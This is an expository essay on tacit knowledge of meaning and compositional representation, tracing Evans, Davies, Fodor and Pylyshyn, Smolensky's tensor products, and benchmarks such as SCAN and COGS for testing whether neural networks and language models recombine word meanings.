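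Revision can also distinguish the rule theory from the folded theory, although learning and losing words do not. Suppose that joining a name to a predicate turns out to describe how a thing used to be, so that "a is F" means that John was bald. A speaker with a single rule of combination can correct all 100 sentences by changing that rule. A speaker whose predicates each contain their own version of the rule would have to make ten corrections, each affecting ten sentences. The title of Davies's 1987 paper, *Tacit Knowledge and Semantic Theory: Can a Five Per Cent Difference Matter?*, refers to the difference between 20 axioms and 21.

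### Davies's memory grid

Davies also found a way for a list to fail in the pattern that a structured competence predicts. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a blog post on this debate, describes his example. A speaker has the list theory written in an inner language. She keeps the 100 results in a memory with ten rows and ten columns, one cell for each sentence. Each cell needs two kinds of nutrient and loses its entry if it doesn't get them.

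We can picture one nutrient flowing along the rows, which correspond to names, and another down the columns, which correspond to predicates. If a blockage cuts off the row for a, the speaker stops understanding all ten sentences about John at once, and a blockage in the column for F does the same to the sentences about baldness. An observer who saw only these losses would wrongly conclude that she had a separate state for each word, when she actually has 100 separate entries, and those in the same row or column share a supply.

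The example undermines the calculation about random losses, because cells on one supply line do not fail independently. It also shows that a common cause can be the wrong sort of cause. The nutrient keeps the entries for a alive, but it has no connection with John. It would keep the ten cells alive just the same if they contained unrelated telephone numbers. Davies's diagnosis was that the causal structure of this memory is not sensitive to the information stored in it.

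The pattern of loss makes the speaker look as if she has a structured competence, even though she has only a list of sentences. Revision is supposed to repair the test by revealing the list. If someone corrects what she has stored for "a is F", the nutrients do not correct the other nine cells in the row or the column, so she changes one sentence where a structured speaker would change ten.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* doubts that this fully solves the problem. Revision ties the causes more closely to the theory than loss did, but perhaps someone could invent an equivalent of the nutrients that mimics revision too. Davies would need to explain what makes a process informational and not merely causal, and according to the post he does not fully do so.

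The doubt is reasonable, but the imitation would have to be much more elaborate. Suppose we add wires that carry a correction from one cell to the rest of its column. If they copied the whole corrected entry, every sentence with F would come to mean that John is grey-haired. They have to replace the part about baldness and keep the part about the person, which requires dividing each entry into two parts. A memory that works this way is no longer a list in any interesting sense. So the revision test seems to detect the reuse of parts, although it doesn't establish what those parts stand for.

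The example shows how damage experiments on language models can mislead. If disabling a component makes a model fail on every sentence about Anna, the component may represent Anna, or it may only be something the model needs to process those sentences, as the cells in a row need their nutrient. Learning is easier to control in a model than in a person, because experimenters can choose the sentences in the model's training data.

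### Structure without meaning

Wright accepted that evidence about learning and loss would be highly significant, but he objected to what Evans wanted to infer from it. Suppose the evidence shows that one state underlies a speaker's use of every sentence containing the expression a. We could keep the list theory, with its 100 truth conditions, and add the purely causal claim that a single neurophysiological state helps to explain her competence with those sentences. This claim mentions a written or spoken mark and a physical state, but not John. Wright therefore saw no reason to prefer a theory whose axioms are about what words mean if the aim is only to reflect the causal structure.

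The printing program in the previous section stores each name once. Deleting "Anna" removes ten sentences, changing the stored string to "Hanna" changes ten, and adding an eleventh name produces ten more. The program passes all three tests for producing strings without representing any person. Evans was trying to explain the ability to judge the conditions under which a sentence is true, which the program lacks. His test, when applied to a language model, should likewise use a task that depends on what the sentences mean, such as answering questions about Anna.

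Even then Wright's objection remains, because a causal structure could respond only to the form of the word "Anna" at every stage. Alexander Miller replied that a theory counts as a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms are literally about, if the conditions on a satisfactory theory guarantee that it yields the sentences' meanings. This is a good defence of calling the whole package a semantic theory, but it does less to show that any particular state inside the speaker is about John. The meanings could come entirely from the 100 truth conditions we entered at the start, while the states contribute only the pattern of sharing.

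Wright also objected that Evans assigned the speaker only 20 states, although the rule theory has 21 axioms and would be useless without the rule of combination. On Evans's definitions, anyone with the right dispositions for the names and predicates already understands the sentences that join them, so the rule describes no further disposition. Wright concluded that Evans had not explained what the rule corresponds to in a speaker. If one correction to the way words combine spread to all 100 sentences, that would be a reason to think that the rule has a basis of its own, even though the folded theory might seem to fit Evans's 20 states better.

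Evans's definitions are also circular, as he admitted. To understand a name is to be disposed to handle it correctly with predicates one understands, and to understand a predicate is to be disposed to handle it correctly with names one understands. Wright granted that this reflects how we ordinarily think about words, but he thought a proper description of a disposition should say when it shows itself without presupposing other dispositions of the same kind. The circularity matters less for an experiment, which can keep the predicates fixed while changing a name, and then keep the names fixed while changing a predicate.

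Wright suggested a comparison with pigeons. We can explain how a pigeon finds its way home by designing a program that would do the same from the information its senses provide, and then investigating how the pigeon embodies that program. This doesn't require the pigeon to know any of the program's contents. Wright saw no general reason why each axiom of such a program should correspond to exactly one physical state. This usefully corrects the count of 20 if we want to apply the idea to neural networks, where a single piece of information may be spread over many numbers. But we would still need the kind of evidence Evans and Davies described to find out whether a speaker embodies the rule theory's program or the list theory's.

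### Why tacit knowledge falls short of thought

Evans did not think that tacit knowledge of a word's meaning was a belief, because he held that a belief must be able to serve many different projects. He compared a person who believes that a substance is poisonous with a rat that has learned to avoid it. The rat only avoids the substance. The person may avoid it too, but depending on what else she believes and wants, she may also keep her children away from it, give it to an enemy, or take small daily doses to build up immunity.

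A speaker uses tacit knowledge of the axiom for *a* only to speak and understand the language. Evans described this knowledge as "inferentially insulated" from the speaker's other thoughts and beliefs, and said that she need not even have the concepts we use to state the axiom. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* goes further and concludes that it is not knowledge at all, since it has no connection with reasons or justification.

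A language model that passed all three tests would therefore have a structured competence with words, which the ability to write sentences does not show by itself. It would not yet meet the generality constraint, which is about the ideas of objects and properties that a thinker thinks with. We would also need to know whether the model can use the state behind every sentence about Anna for other tasks, such as planning a surprise party for her.

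### Tacit knowledge in language models

Davies also concluded, in 1990, that neural networks of the usual kind could not have tacit knowledge. Budding argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2025) that language models can. Tacit knowledge in this sense lies between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A system has explicit knowledge if it stores the rule and consults it, as an old-fashioned expert system consults its database. It merely conforms if its inputs and outputs fit the rule, whatever happens in between. It has tacit knowledge if the rule describes an internal structure that causes its behaviour, even though nobody wrote the rule there.

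Davies set three conditions. The first, semantic description, requires that the system's inputs and outputs represent something. The second, causal systematicity, requires that when several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, one common mechanism produces those outputs from those inputs. The third, syntactic structure, requires that the inputs in such a group share a property that engages this mechanism. "Syntactic" here refers to a physical property of the input that determines how the system processes it, not to grammar.

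Budding holds that language models meet the semantic description condition because they take in and produce words, which conventionally refer to things. That makes the condition easy to meet, since the printing program's sentences have conventional meanings too.

Causal systematicity is the main condition. Budding illustrates it with a small network that names the city where a tourist attraction is. "The Eiffel Tower is the main tourist attraction in ..." and "To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to the city of ..." should both produce "Paris" through one mechanism, and prompts about the Brandenburg Gate should produce "Berlin" through another. A network that memorised each prompt separately could give the same answers, but changing one memorised link would affect only one prompt, while changing a shared mechanism would change the answers to every prompt about the Eiffel Tower.

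Budding's evidence that a real model works in the first way comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022). They edited the weights of GPT-J, an early language model, so that it gave a new answer to a factual prompt. The edited model usually gave the new answer to paraphrases of the prompt as well, and its answers about unrelated facts usually did not change. Budding calls this "compelling—albeit preliminary—evidence" that some models have tacit knowledge.

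This supports something weaker than a structured competence in Evans's sense. Paraphrases about the Eiffel Tower's location all express one fact, so they belong in a single cell of Evans's grid. A model with a separate state for each fact would pass the test, and so would a list theory that allowed several wordings of each of its 100 sentences. Davies's condition is always relative to a pattern, so a model could be causally systematic across paraphrases of "a is F" without being so across "a is F", "a is G" and "a is H".

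The edits also differ from the kind of revision that would distinguish the theories. Someone who comes to believe that the Eiffel Tower has moved to Rome changes her mind about one fact. She still takes "the Eiffel Tower" to stand for the same thing and "is in Paris" to mean the same thing, and she rightly goes on believing that the Louvre is in Paris. A structured speaker and a list-like speaker could both do that. Applying Davies's test would require changing how the model interprets a word and then checking all the sentences that contain it, including those not used to make the change.

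Budding acknowledges several limits to this evidence. The edits sometimes failed to carry over to paraphrases and sometimes disturbed unrelated facts, perhaps because the same parts of a network take part in many processes. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits where the original method had located the fact, so a successful edit may not reveal where the common cause is. The cause might also extend over several layers. The evidence also comes from only one model, GPT-J. Budding thinks it reasonable to expect the same of more recent models, but has not shown it.

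Davies required syntactic structure, and this condition led him to exclude most neural networks. A network may represent "coffee" by one pattern of activity in "drinking coffee" and a somewhat different one in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns share no property, nothing ensures that they engage the same mechanism. Budding replies that the condition is too strict, and that it is enough if a model represents inputs with similar meanings by nearby vectors, so that it tends to process them similarly.

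Nearness seems too weak on its own. Models learn their vectors from the contexts in which words occur, and "Paris" and "Berlin" occur in many of the same contexts, as do "tall" and "short". Words with close vectors may therefore need quite different treatment. In one sense, a language model already meets Davies's strict condition, because its input vector for "coffee" is always the same. Context changes the vector in later layers, but two different vectors can still have a component in common, just as two different sums can share a term. The differences that worried Davies therefore do not by themselves show that nothing is shared.

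## How recombinable parts can be carried by vectors

No stretch of the numbers in a hidden state is the name "Anna" in the way that four letters of a printed sentence are. Similarly, 12 + 5 and 12 + 9 share a term, but you can't find the 12 in the answers, 17 and 21. From the late 1980s, philosophers and cognitive scientists argued about whether a list of numbers can have parts in the sense that matters for thought. They were thinking of much smaller networks, but the formats they described could occur in any system that computes with vectors.

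### Parts that are present and parts that can be recovered

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), took the stricter view. They compared two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first writes expressions on a tape, and its rule is to write P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears. The expression "A&B" contains the expression "A" as a part. Because the rule depends only on form, it also works on "(A∨B∨C)&(D∨E∨F)", where ∨ means "or". The second machine is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" activates a node labelled "A". It draws the same inference, but its "A&B" node has no parts. Only the label has parts, and the network would run the same way with any other labels.

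Fodor and Pylyshyn called systems like the tape machine Classical. In a Classical system, complex representations contain simpler ones, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of these parts and how they are arranged. The system's processes also respond to the arrangement. For a brain to be Classical in their sense, the parts and their arrangement would have to correspond to physical properties that cause its behaviour.

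A pattern of activity spread over many units may lack parts of this kind, because the individual units may not represent anything. Fodor and Pylyshyn were right about that, but as Chalmers (1993) pointed out in *Connectionism and compositionality*, it doesn't follow that such patterns must lack meaningful parts. He also thought that their argument would rule out networks that clearly can handle structured expressions. Both sides accepted that a network can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Such a network would handle structured expressions, yet nothing in the argument exempted it. Chalmers concluded that Fodor and Pylyshyn had wrongly generalised from networks with one node per concept to networks with distributed patterns. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* notes that their conclusion could still be true even though the argument for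 it is bad.

Van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, described an alternative to concatenative schemes that he thought Fodor and Pylyshyn had overlooked. In a concatenative scheme, such as written English, the whole contains an instance of every part. A merely functional scheme does not require this, but it must have general, effective and reliable processes for building the whole from its parts and for recovering the parts.

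His example turns logical formulas into numbers. Suppose that the sign for "not" has the number 3 and the letter P has the number 5. The code for "not P" is then

2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944

In 1944 = 2³ × 3⁵, the exponent of 2 gives the first symbol (3, for "not") and the exponent of 3 gives the second (5, for P). Factorising 1944 recovers both symbols in the right order, although the numeral "1944" contains neither a 3 nor a 5. The opposite order would give 2⁵ × 3³ = 864. We can also replace P without factorising the number. If Q has the number 7, multiplying by 3² changes a P in second place to a Q, so the code for "not Q" is 1944 × 9 = 17,496.

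The word "general" in van Gelder's definition rules out schemes that only list sentences. Suppose someone numbers the 100 sentences of Evans's grid at random from 1 to 100 and writes the numbers in a code book. She can reliably encode and decode every sentence in the grid, but she has no number for a sentence with an eleventh name. Recovering "Anna" from a vector is therefore not enough to show that the vector has a part for Anna. We also need to know how the vectors for different sentences are related.

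### Adding names to predicates

The simplest possibility is that the vector for a sentence is the sum of a vector for the name and a vector for the predicate:

v(a is F) = a + F

The table uses vectors of two numbers, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| | tall = (0, 5) | hungry = (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Anna = (1, 2) | (1, 7) | (5, 3) |
| Boris = (3, 0) | (3, 5) | (7, 1) |

Changing "tall" to "hungry" adds (4, −4) in both rows. If the vector for "Boris is hungry" were missing, we could therefore work it out from the other three:

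v(Boris is hungry) = v(Boris is tall) + v(Anna is hungry) − v(Anna is tall)
= (3, 5) + (5, 3) − (1, 7) = (7, 1)

Vectors for single words sometimes show this pattern. Millière and Buckner mention Word2Vec, a 2013 system that learned a vector for each word from the contexts it appeared in. The vector for king − man + woman was close to the vector for queen.

In Evans's grid of ten names and ten predicates, we can reach any sentence from "a is F" by changing the name, the predicate or both. Each change adds a fixed vector. There are nine possible changes of name and nine of predicate, so we can build all 100 sentence vectors from 1 + 9 + 9 = 19 vectors, which means they span at most 19 dimensions. A set of 100 unrelated vectors of 768 numbers each would almost certainly span 100 dimensions. Evans's structured learner also needed 19 sentences to work out the rest.

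From the sentence vectors, we can work out the difference between the two names, such as the step from Anna to Boris, and the difference between the two predicates. We can't work out the exact vector for each part, because adding (10, 10) to both names in the table and subtracting it from both predicates leaves all four sentence vectors the same.

A more serious problem is that addition ignores order. If John is (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1) and "loves" is (2, 2), then "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" are both (6, 5). Chalmers notes that a network with one node per concept has the same problem if it can only switch on the nodes for the concepts involved. Millière and Buckner say that averaging the vectors of all the words in a phrase has this problem too, since it gives "a law book" and "a book law" the same vector.

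Even simple sentences cause trouble when there are two of them. Adding the vectors for "Anna is tall" and "Boris is hungry" gives (1, 7) + (7, 1) = (8, 8). "Anna is hungry" and "Boris is tall" give (5, 3) + (3, 5) = (8, 8) as well. This isn't an accident of the numbers. We can rearrange the equation for the missing vector to get

v(Anna is tall) + v(Boris is hungry) = v(Anna is hungry) + v(Boris is tall)

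So the property that makes new combinations predictable also makes it impossible to tell from the total who is tall. Binding is cognitive scientists' term for keeping track of which property or role goes with which thing. Having a hidden state for each token helps a language model with binding, because the model doesn't have to put everything into one vector. But the problem returns whenever a single hidden state carries information about both Anna and Boris.

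### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, solved the binding problem by multiplying vectors before adding them. He analysed a structure into roles and the fillers that occupy them. In "John loves Mary", John fills the role of the one who loves, and Mary fills the role of the one who is loved. Each role and each filler has its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, we take the tensor product (⊗) of their vectors, which contains every product of a number from one vector and a number from the other. We then add the results.

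Let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1) as before, and let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of beloved (1, −1). Then

John ⊗ lover = (1, 1, 2, 2)
Mary ⊗ beloved = (3, −3, 1, −1)
John loves Mary = (4, −2, 3, 1)

If they change places,

Mary ⊗ lover = (3, 3, 1, 1)
John ⊗ beloved = (1, −1, 2, −2)
Mary loves John = (4, 2, 3, −1)

The two sentences now have different vectors, and we can work out from them who plays which role. To find the lover, we take half the sum of the first two numbers and half the sum of the last two. For "John loves Mary" this gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is John's vector. To find the person loved, we take half the differences, which gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, Mary's vector. The same calculations show that Mary is the lover in the other sentence.

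None of the four numbers comes from John alone. If we had chosen (1, 0) for lover and (0, 1) for beloved, "John loves Mary" would have been (1, 3, 2, 1), with John's numbers in first and third place and Mary's in second and fourth. This is like giving each role its own storage slot. Smolensky showed that nearly all earlier ways of representing structured data in networks were special cases of his format, and many of them used slots of this kind.

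Exact recovery requires the role vectors to be independent, so that none is a weighted sum of the others. With two numbers per role, only two roles can be independent. The example leaves out "loves", which is the same in both sentences, and giving it a role would require at least three numbers per role. The vectors also grow quickly. Binding a filler of 768 numbers to a role of three numbers gives a product of 2,304 numbers. To represent "Boris thinks that John loves Mary", a network might bind John to a role inside another role, which takes 6,912 numbers. Smolensky's format can still represent structures that are too large for the network, but recovery gradually becomes less accurate.

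We can also multiply a name by a predicate, so that v(a is F) = a ⊗ F. This distinguishes "Anna is tall and Boris is hungry" from "Anna is hungry and Boris is tall". With ten independent name vectors and ten independent predicate vectors, however, the 100 products span 100 dimensions, as an unstructured list would. We can still predict the missing sentence from three others, but by multiplication and division. For example, the first number of Boris ⊗ hungry is 3 × 4 = 12, which we can calculate from numbers in the other three products as 15 × 4 / 5.

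Finding 19 dimensions would therefore be good evidence of addition, but finding 100 would not be good evidence of a list. Researchers have investigated which format, if either, a trained model uses, partly by changing its hidden states while it runs.

### Whether recovered parts do anything

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published 1990) rejected Smolensky's solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*. In a passage quoted in Aydede's *Language of Thought* (1997), they stipulate that one expression is a Classical constituent of another only if "the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened", meaning that an instance of the part must exist whenever an instance of the whole does. When a network holds (4, −2, 3, 1), no set of its units holds John's vector, (1, 2). Fodor and McLaughlin were willing to grant that tensor products have constituents "in an extended sense",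 but accused Smolensky of confusing having a structure with representing one. They also argued that constituents that are not there cannot cause anything.

This objection has some force, because any vector is a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways. For example, (4, −2, 3, 1) is also (2, 0, 0, 0) + (2, −2, 3, 1), and nobody would call those two vectors parts of a thought about John. We need a reason to single out the division into John and Mary, and the best candidate is how the rest of the network uses the vector. Networks compute weighted sums, so a later unit can use the weights ½, ½, 0 and 0 to compute the first number of the lover's vector in one step. If the answer to "Who loves Mary?" depends on that unit and a matching one for the second number, then John's contribution affects the answer, even though no separate copy of his vector existed beforehand. If nothing later in the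 network depends on John's contribution, Fodor and McLaughlin are right that it plays no causal role.

Chalmers wanted to show that a network could use structure without first extracting the parts. He thought a network that always extracted them would merely be implementing a Classical machine. He used a network of Pollack's design to compress sentences into vectors of 13 numbers. The sentences were 125 active ones like "John loves Michael", with five possible words in each of three positions, and their 125 passive counterparts, like "Michael is loved by John". A second network learned to turn the vector for an active sentence directly into the vector for its passive counterpart. Chalmers trained it on 75 pairs and tested it on the other 50 active sentences. All 50 results decoded to the correct passive sentence, and a network trained in the opposite direction did equally well.

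This is good evidence against Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that processes can respond to structure only if the whole contains its parts. Chalmers also argues, convincingly, that the second network was not a lookup table, since it had never seen the 50 test pairs. But the first network had learned to compress all 250 sentences, so the test sentences were new only to the second. The second network also trained on 75 of the 125 pairs, which is a large share. If the vectors had been simple sums, 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13 well-chosen sentences would have determined the rest. Chalmers concedes that people don't need to encounter more than half of the possible sentences to learn such a transformation, and says that he did not intend the network as a model of learning.

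The experiment also didn't identify a component for John that was the same in every sentence. Chalmers thought that concepts in such networks didn't need a fixed pattern that always and only represents them. Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, calls a model syntactically compositional if we can analyse it through its parts, and semantically compositional if it behaves as though it had such an analysis, even if we can't provide one. Chalmers's network is at least semantically compositional over his 125 sentences, but the generality constraint, understood as a claim about the parts of thoughts, requires more than compositional behaviour.

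Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that it is a law that minds are systematic, and that an explanation must show why they have to be. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, they complain that someone could just as easily wire a network so that it can represent aRb if and only if it can represent "the last of the Mohicans". Chalmers replied that a differently wired brain might not be systematic either. He thought the relevant question was whether a system would still become systematic if it developed in a different environment, and he admitted that nobody could yet answer this for networks. The objection matters less for a question about one trained model, because we can investigate whether its representations recombine without explaining why they had to. It would matter more if someone used results from that model to support a claim about all language models.

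Aydede questioned what the two sides were disagreeing about. He argued that a network has a language of thought if it really has combinatorial structure and processes that respond to it, whether or not its representations physically contain their parts. He did not claim that any existing network met these conditions. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, had also denied that structured representation was the main point of disagreement, since connectionists had often tried to build it into their networks. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) describes it as generally unclear whether the proposed networks met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, and McLaughlin (2009) was still defending the challenge in *Systematicity redux*. We don't need to decide whether such a network counts as Classical to apply the generality constraint, because Evans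 left open what the parts of a thought consist of.

### How freely the parts must combine

A representational scheme can have real parts that combine only within a narrow range. A weather map can show rain over Leeds and sun over York, or the other way round, but no arrangement of its symbols means that Leeds is expensive. Shea contrasts general-purpose with special-purpose compositionality in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*. The weather map's compositionality is special-purpose, and that of Carruthers's honeybee may be too. Human thought seems to be general-purpose, since someone who can think about Leeds can think that it is rainy, expensive or overrated.

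For Evans, this freedom is a condition on having thoughts at all. Shea doesn't think it has to be a condition on having concepts. He picks out concepts by pointing to examples, the freely recombinable elements of the thoughts we entertain when we deliberate. Since the examples settle what he is talking about, he can allow that we are wrong about some of their properties. If people turned out to deliberate with representations that have only special-purpose compositionality, connected by a clever system of inferences, Shea would say that we had been mistaken about what concepts are like, not that people lack them.

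Shea also allows a narrower definition of having concepts that requires only the capacity for general-purpose combination. Young children, computational systems and perhaps some animals could then have concepts. But that capacity alone would not give them the powerful forms of inference he attributes to people, who can also use a concept to run simulations in special-purpose systems, such as those for perception and movement. On Shea's view, then, a language model that failed to recombine its representations freely might still have concepts in some useful sense, although it would violate the generality constraint.

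Neither addition nor tensor products guarantee general-purpose compositionality. A model might add vectors for people to vectors for moods, but use an unrelated mechanism to combine people with places. Its representations of ten people in each of ten moods could then look perfectly structured, even if its representations of "Anna is angry" and "Anna is in Leeds" had no part in common.

### Five conditions for representational recombination

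The following five conditions are meant to make the idea of representational recombination definite enough to test. They are drawn here from Evans's principle and the dispute over vectors; none of these authors lists them together.

1. A shared part: the states for "Anna is tall" and "Anna is hungry" have the same component for Anna. Its numbers may look different in different roles, as John's do in (1, 1, 2, 2) and (1, −1, 2, −2), as long as the recipe for each role recovers the same filler. Exact sameness would be too strict. According to Vegner and colleagues, even Fodor and Pylyshyn required a word to make only "approximately the same semantic contribution" to each sentence.

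2. Sensitivity to role: the model represents "John loves Mary" differently from "Mary loves John", and keeps track of who is tall when it has read about both Anna and Boris. Tensor products do this and simple sums don't.

3. Substitutability: replacing Anna's component with Boris's turns the state for "Anna is tall" into one that functions as the state for "Boris is tall", without disturbing the part for tallness. The random code book fails here, because its numbers have no parts to replace.

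4. Use by later processing: what the model goes on to do depends on the component, and depends on it in a way that suits what the component is supposed to represent. If a researcher can recover Anna's vector but the model's answers about Anna never depend on it, Fodor and McLaughlin's objection applies.

5. Coverage of unusual combinations: the same parts work in combinations that the training text rarely or never contains, such as "The archbishop is double-jointed", and across different topics. Otherwise the model may have only special-purpose compositionality, or separate states for the combinations that it has met most often.

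## Experiments that withhold combinations during training

An experimenter who trains a small network from scratch can choose every sentence in its training data, which nobody can do for a child. Suppose she trains it on 60 of the 100 sentences in Evans's grid and tests it on the other 40. Each of the 40 is a held-out combination, meaning that its name and predicate both appeared in training, but never together. If the network handles these sentences correctly, it can't have memorized them. This is the learning test from Evans's paper, with a complete record of what the learner was trained on.

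The task has to involve more than grammar, or the printing program would pass. In many of these experiments, the network translates each sentence into, for example, a series of actions or a logical formula, so the right answer depends on what each word contributes. How much the test sentences differ from the training sentences also matters.

### Hadley's three levels

Robert Hadley proposed a scale for this difference in 1994, and Vegner and colleagues use it to grade modern tests.

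A network is weakly systematic if it can handle new combinations of familiar words, as long as each word appeared in the same grammatical position during training. Such a network, trained on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", can handle "Mary loves John".

Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences inside sentences. If the network has also learned "Jim thinks that John loves Mary", it can handle "Jim thinks that Mary loves John". Each word in the inner sentence has already appeared in the same position in some simple sentence.

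A strongly systematic network can handle a word in a position where the word never appeared during training. If "Mary" appeared only as the one who is loved, the network can still handle "Mary loves John", alone or inside a longer sentence. Hadley thought strong systematicity came closest to what people do.

Weak systematicity is enough for Evans's grid, where names are always subjects, but not for the full generality constraint. Loving John is also a property, so a person who has so far thought of Mary only as someone who is loved must be able to think that she loves John.

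### SCAN

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) built the SCAN commands from 13 words. "Jump left" means turn left and jump, and "jump thrice" means jump three times. The words make 102 simple commands of up to four words, such as "walk around left thrice". Joining any two of these with "and" or "after" gives another 20,808 commands (2 × 102 × 102), for a total of 20,910.

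Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time and carries a state forward. They split the commands between training and testing in several ways. The table gives the best average score for each split and the level Vegner and colleagues assign to it.

| Split | Commands held out for testing | Level | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | a random 20% | probably weak | 99.8% |
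| Length | all that need more than 22 actions | at least quasi | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | all that combine "turn left" with other words | strong, without nesting | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | all that combine "jump" with other words | strong, without nesting | 1.2% |

The networks did well on the random split even with little training data. One network got about 93% of the test commands right after training on 4% of all commands, and about 54% after training on 2%. But even in the 2% sample, every simple command in the test set also occurred in the training set, eight times on average. A network could therefore treat each of the 102 simple commands as an unbroken whole and still get everything right, provided it had learned what "and" and "after" do. The result is good evidence that the networks recombined phrases, but little evidence about whether they recombined words.

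In the "jump" split, the training data contain "jump" only by itself, but contain "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of command. The network then has to carry out commands such as "jump twice", and it almost always fails. It does much better on "turn left", which Lake and Baroni attribute to the outputs it is trained to produce. The action of turning left also occurs in the answers to commands like "walk left", so the network gets plenty of practice in using it, while the action of jumping occurs only in the answer to "jump".

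They also compared the network's internal states by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The nearest neighbour of "run" was "look", at 0.73, while the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network had not learned that "jump" was similar to the other verbs, so it did not apply what it had learned about them to "jump".

The "jump" test may be unfair, since nothing in the training data indicates that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk". Lake and Baroni therefore added some longer commands with "jump" to the training set. The score on the remaining "jump" commands was 38.3% with eight of these additions, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. This improvement was gradual, whereas a learner with a rule for "twice" and a meaning for "jump" would have improved all at once.

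Some strange mistakes remained despite the high score for "turn left". One network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". All 45 commands it got wrong joined another command to plain "turn left" or to "turn left thrice". It could carry out both of these on their own. These errors are hard to explain if the network used a single state for "turn left" in every command.

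*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested networks on new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right", instead of on the nearly unknown verb. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports that recurrent networks failed this test too. Convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, did better on SCAN, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes their errors as unsystematic.

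### Why a high score on SCAN proves little

In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) raised a network's score by cutting the connections through which it receives information about the actions it has already produced. On the "turn left" split, the average score of one type of network rose from 59.1% to 90.8%.

They then reversed the task, so that the network read the actions and wrote a command. This requires the network to keep track of its own output. For example, walking followed by jumping can be written as "walk and jump" or "jump after walk", so the right connecting word depends on which verb the network wrote first. The intact network scored 55.9% on the reversed "turn left" split, and the cut one scored 16.9%. With 32 extra "jump" commands in training, two kinds of cut network reached 100% on SCAN's "jump" test, but only 10.9% and 15.9% on the reversed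 version.

A network can therefore succeed on SCAN by moving a pointer along the command and translating more or less word by word. Bastings and colleagues see no interesting composition in this. Such a translator reuses one entry for each word, so it isn't a list of sentences in Evans's sense, but it is much more like the printing program than like someone who understands the command. Success on held-out commands rules out a list of sentences but not this kind of substitution.

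The failures also depended partly on the training procedure. Lake and Baroni taught an English-to-French network the invented word "daxy" through the single sentence "I am daxy", and it correctly translated only one of eight new sentences containing the word. Bastings and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training procedure and got 70.8% accuracy.

### COGS and the effect of notation

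Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published COGS in 2020. It uses sentences that are closer to ordinary English and asks the network to translate them into logical formulas. In its notation, the formula for "A dog chased Emma" is

```
dog(x_1) AND chase.agent(x_2, x_1) AND chase.theme(x_2, Emma)
```

The agent is the one who chases and the theme is the one who gets chased. The numbers are the words' positions in the sentence, counting from zero.

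Some test sentences put a name in a new role, and others nest clauses more deeply than any training sentence. In the hardest kind, training includes phrases like "the cake on the table" only as objects ("Emma ate the cake on the table"), and the network must interpret one as a subject ("The cake on the table burned"). Vegner and colleagues count all of these as tests of strong systematicity. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) surveys earlier results in which every model scored 0% on the hardest kind.

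Wu and colleagues suspected that the notation was lowering scores, so they deleted the "x" and the underscore in front of each number, which add nothing to the meaning. In one test, the network must interpret a name as the object of a verb, although that name appeared only in isolation during training. On this test, the score of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, rose from 62.4% to 81.1%.

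Deeper nesting raises a different problem because it also makes sentences longer. The correct formula then contains position numbers that were absent from training. Wu and colleagues joined training sentences together to make longer ones without deeper nesting. Their networks then did much better than any in the earlier literature, because the earlier failures had come mostly from length.

Moving the object to the front of some training sentences raised the transformer's score on sentences like "The cake on the table burned" from 0% to 18.6%. Adding sentences like "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" instead raised it to 24.7%, and to 82.7% in an easier notation. But these added sentences also show the network that a subject can have a phrase attached to it, so only part of the improvement can be due to the notation.

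Wu and colleagues also argue that this test may be unfair. Languages often treat subjects and objects differently, so a learner who has seen such phrases only in objects could reasonably conclude that they occur nowhere else. The right answer seems obvious to us because we already know English.

Their revised test, ReCOGS, replaces the position numbers with random ones and accepts any formula with the right meaning. It remains difficult, and on the sentences with modified subjects a recurrent network scored 13.4% and a transformer 4.5%. Restoring the position numbers raised the overall scores, so the old notation had also made parts of the test easier. Róbert Csordás and colleagues had raised an overall COGS score from 35% to 81% by changing how the network encodes word positions and how long it trains. If changes like these can raise scores this much, a low score on such a test is weak evidence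 that a network lacks recombinable representations.

### Teaching networks to recombine

In their first paper, Lake and Baroni suggested exposing a network to many small environments that share the same kinds of rule. They used this idea, called meta-learning, in a 2023 *Nature* paper with "human-like systematic generalization" in its title. Their network practised working out what new words mean from a few examples and using them in new combinations. An ordinary network can therefore learn to recombine when its training rewards it for doing so, but this doesn't show whether it would learn to without that reward.

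The order of examples can also help. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025), a model trained on inputs with examples of the component tasks could do an unseen combined task without any examples of it. Its internal states represented the quantities it needed to combine, unlike those of a model trained only on examples of the combined task.

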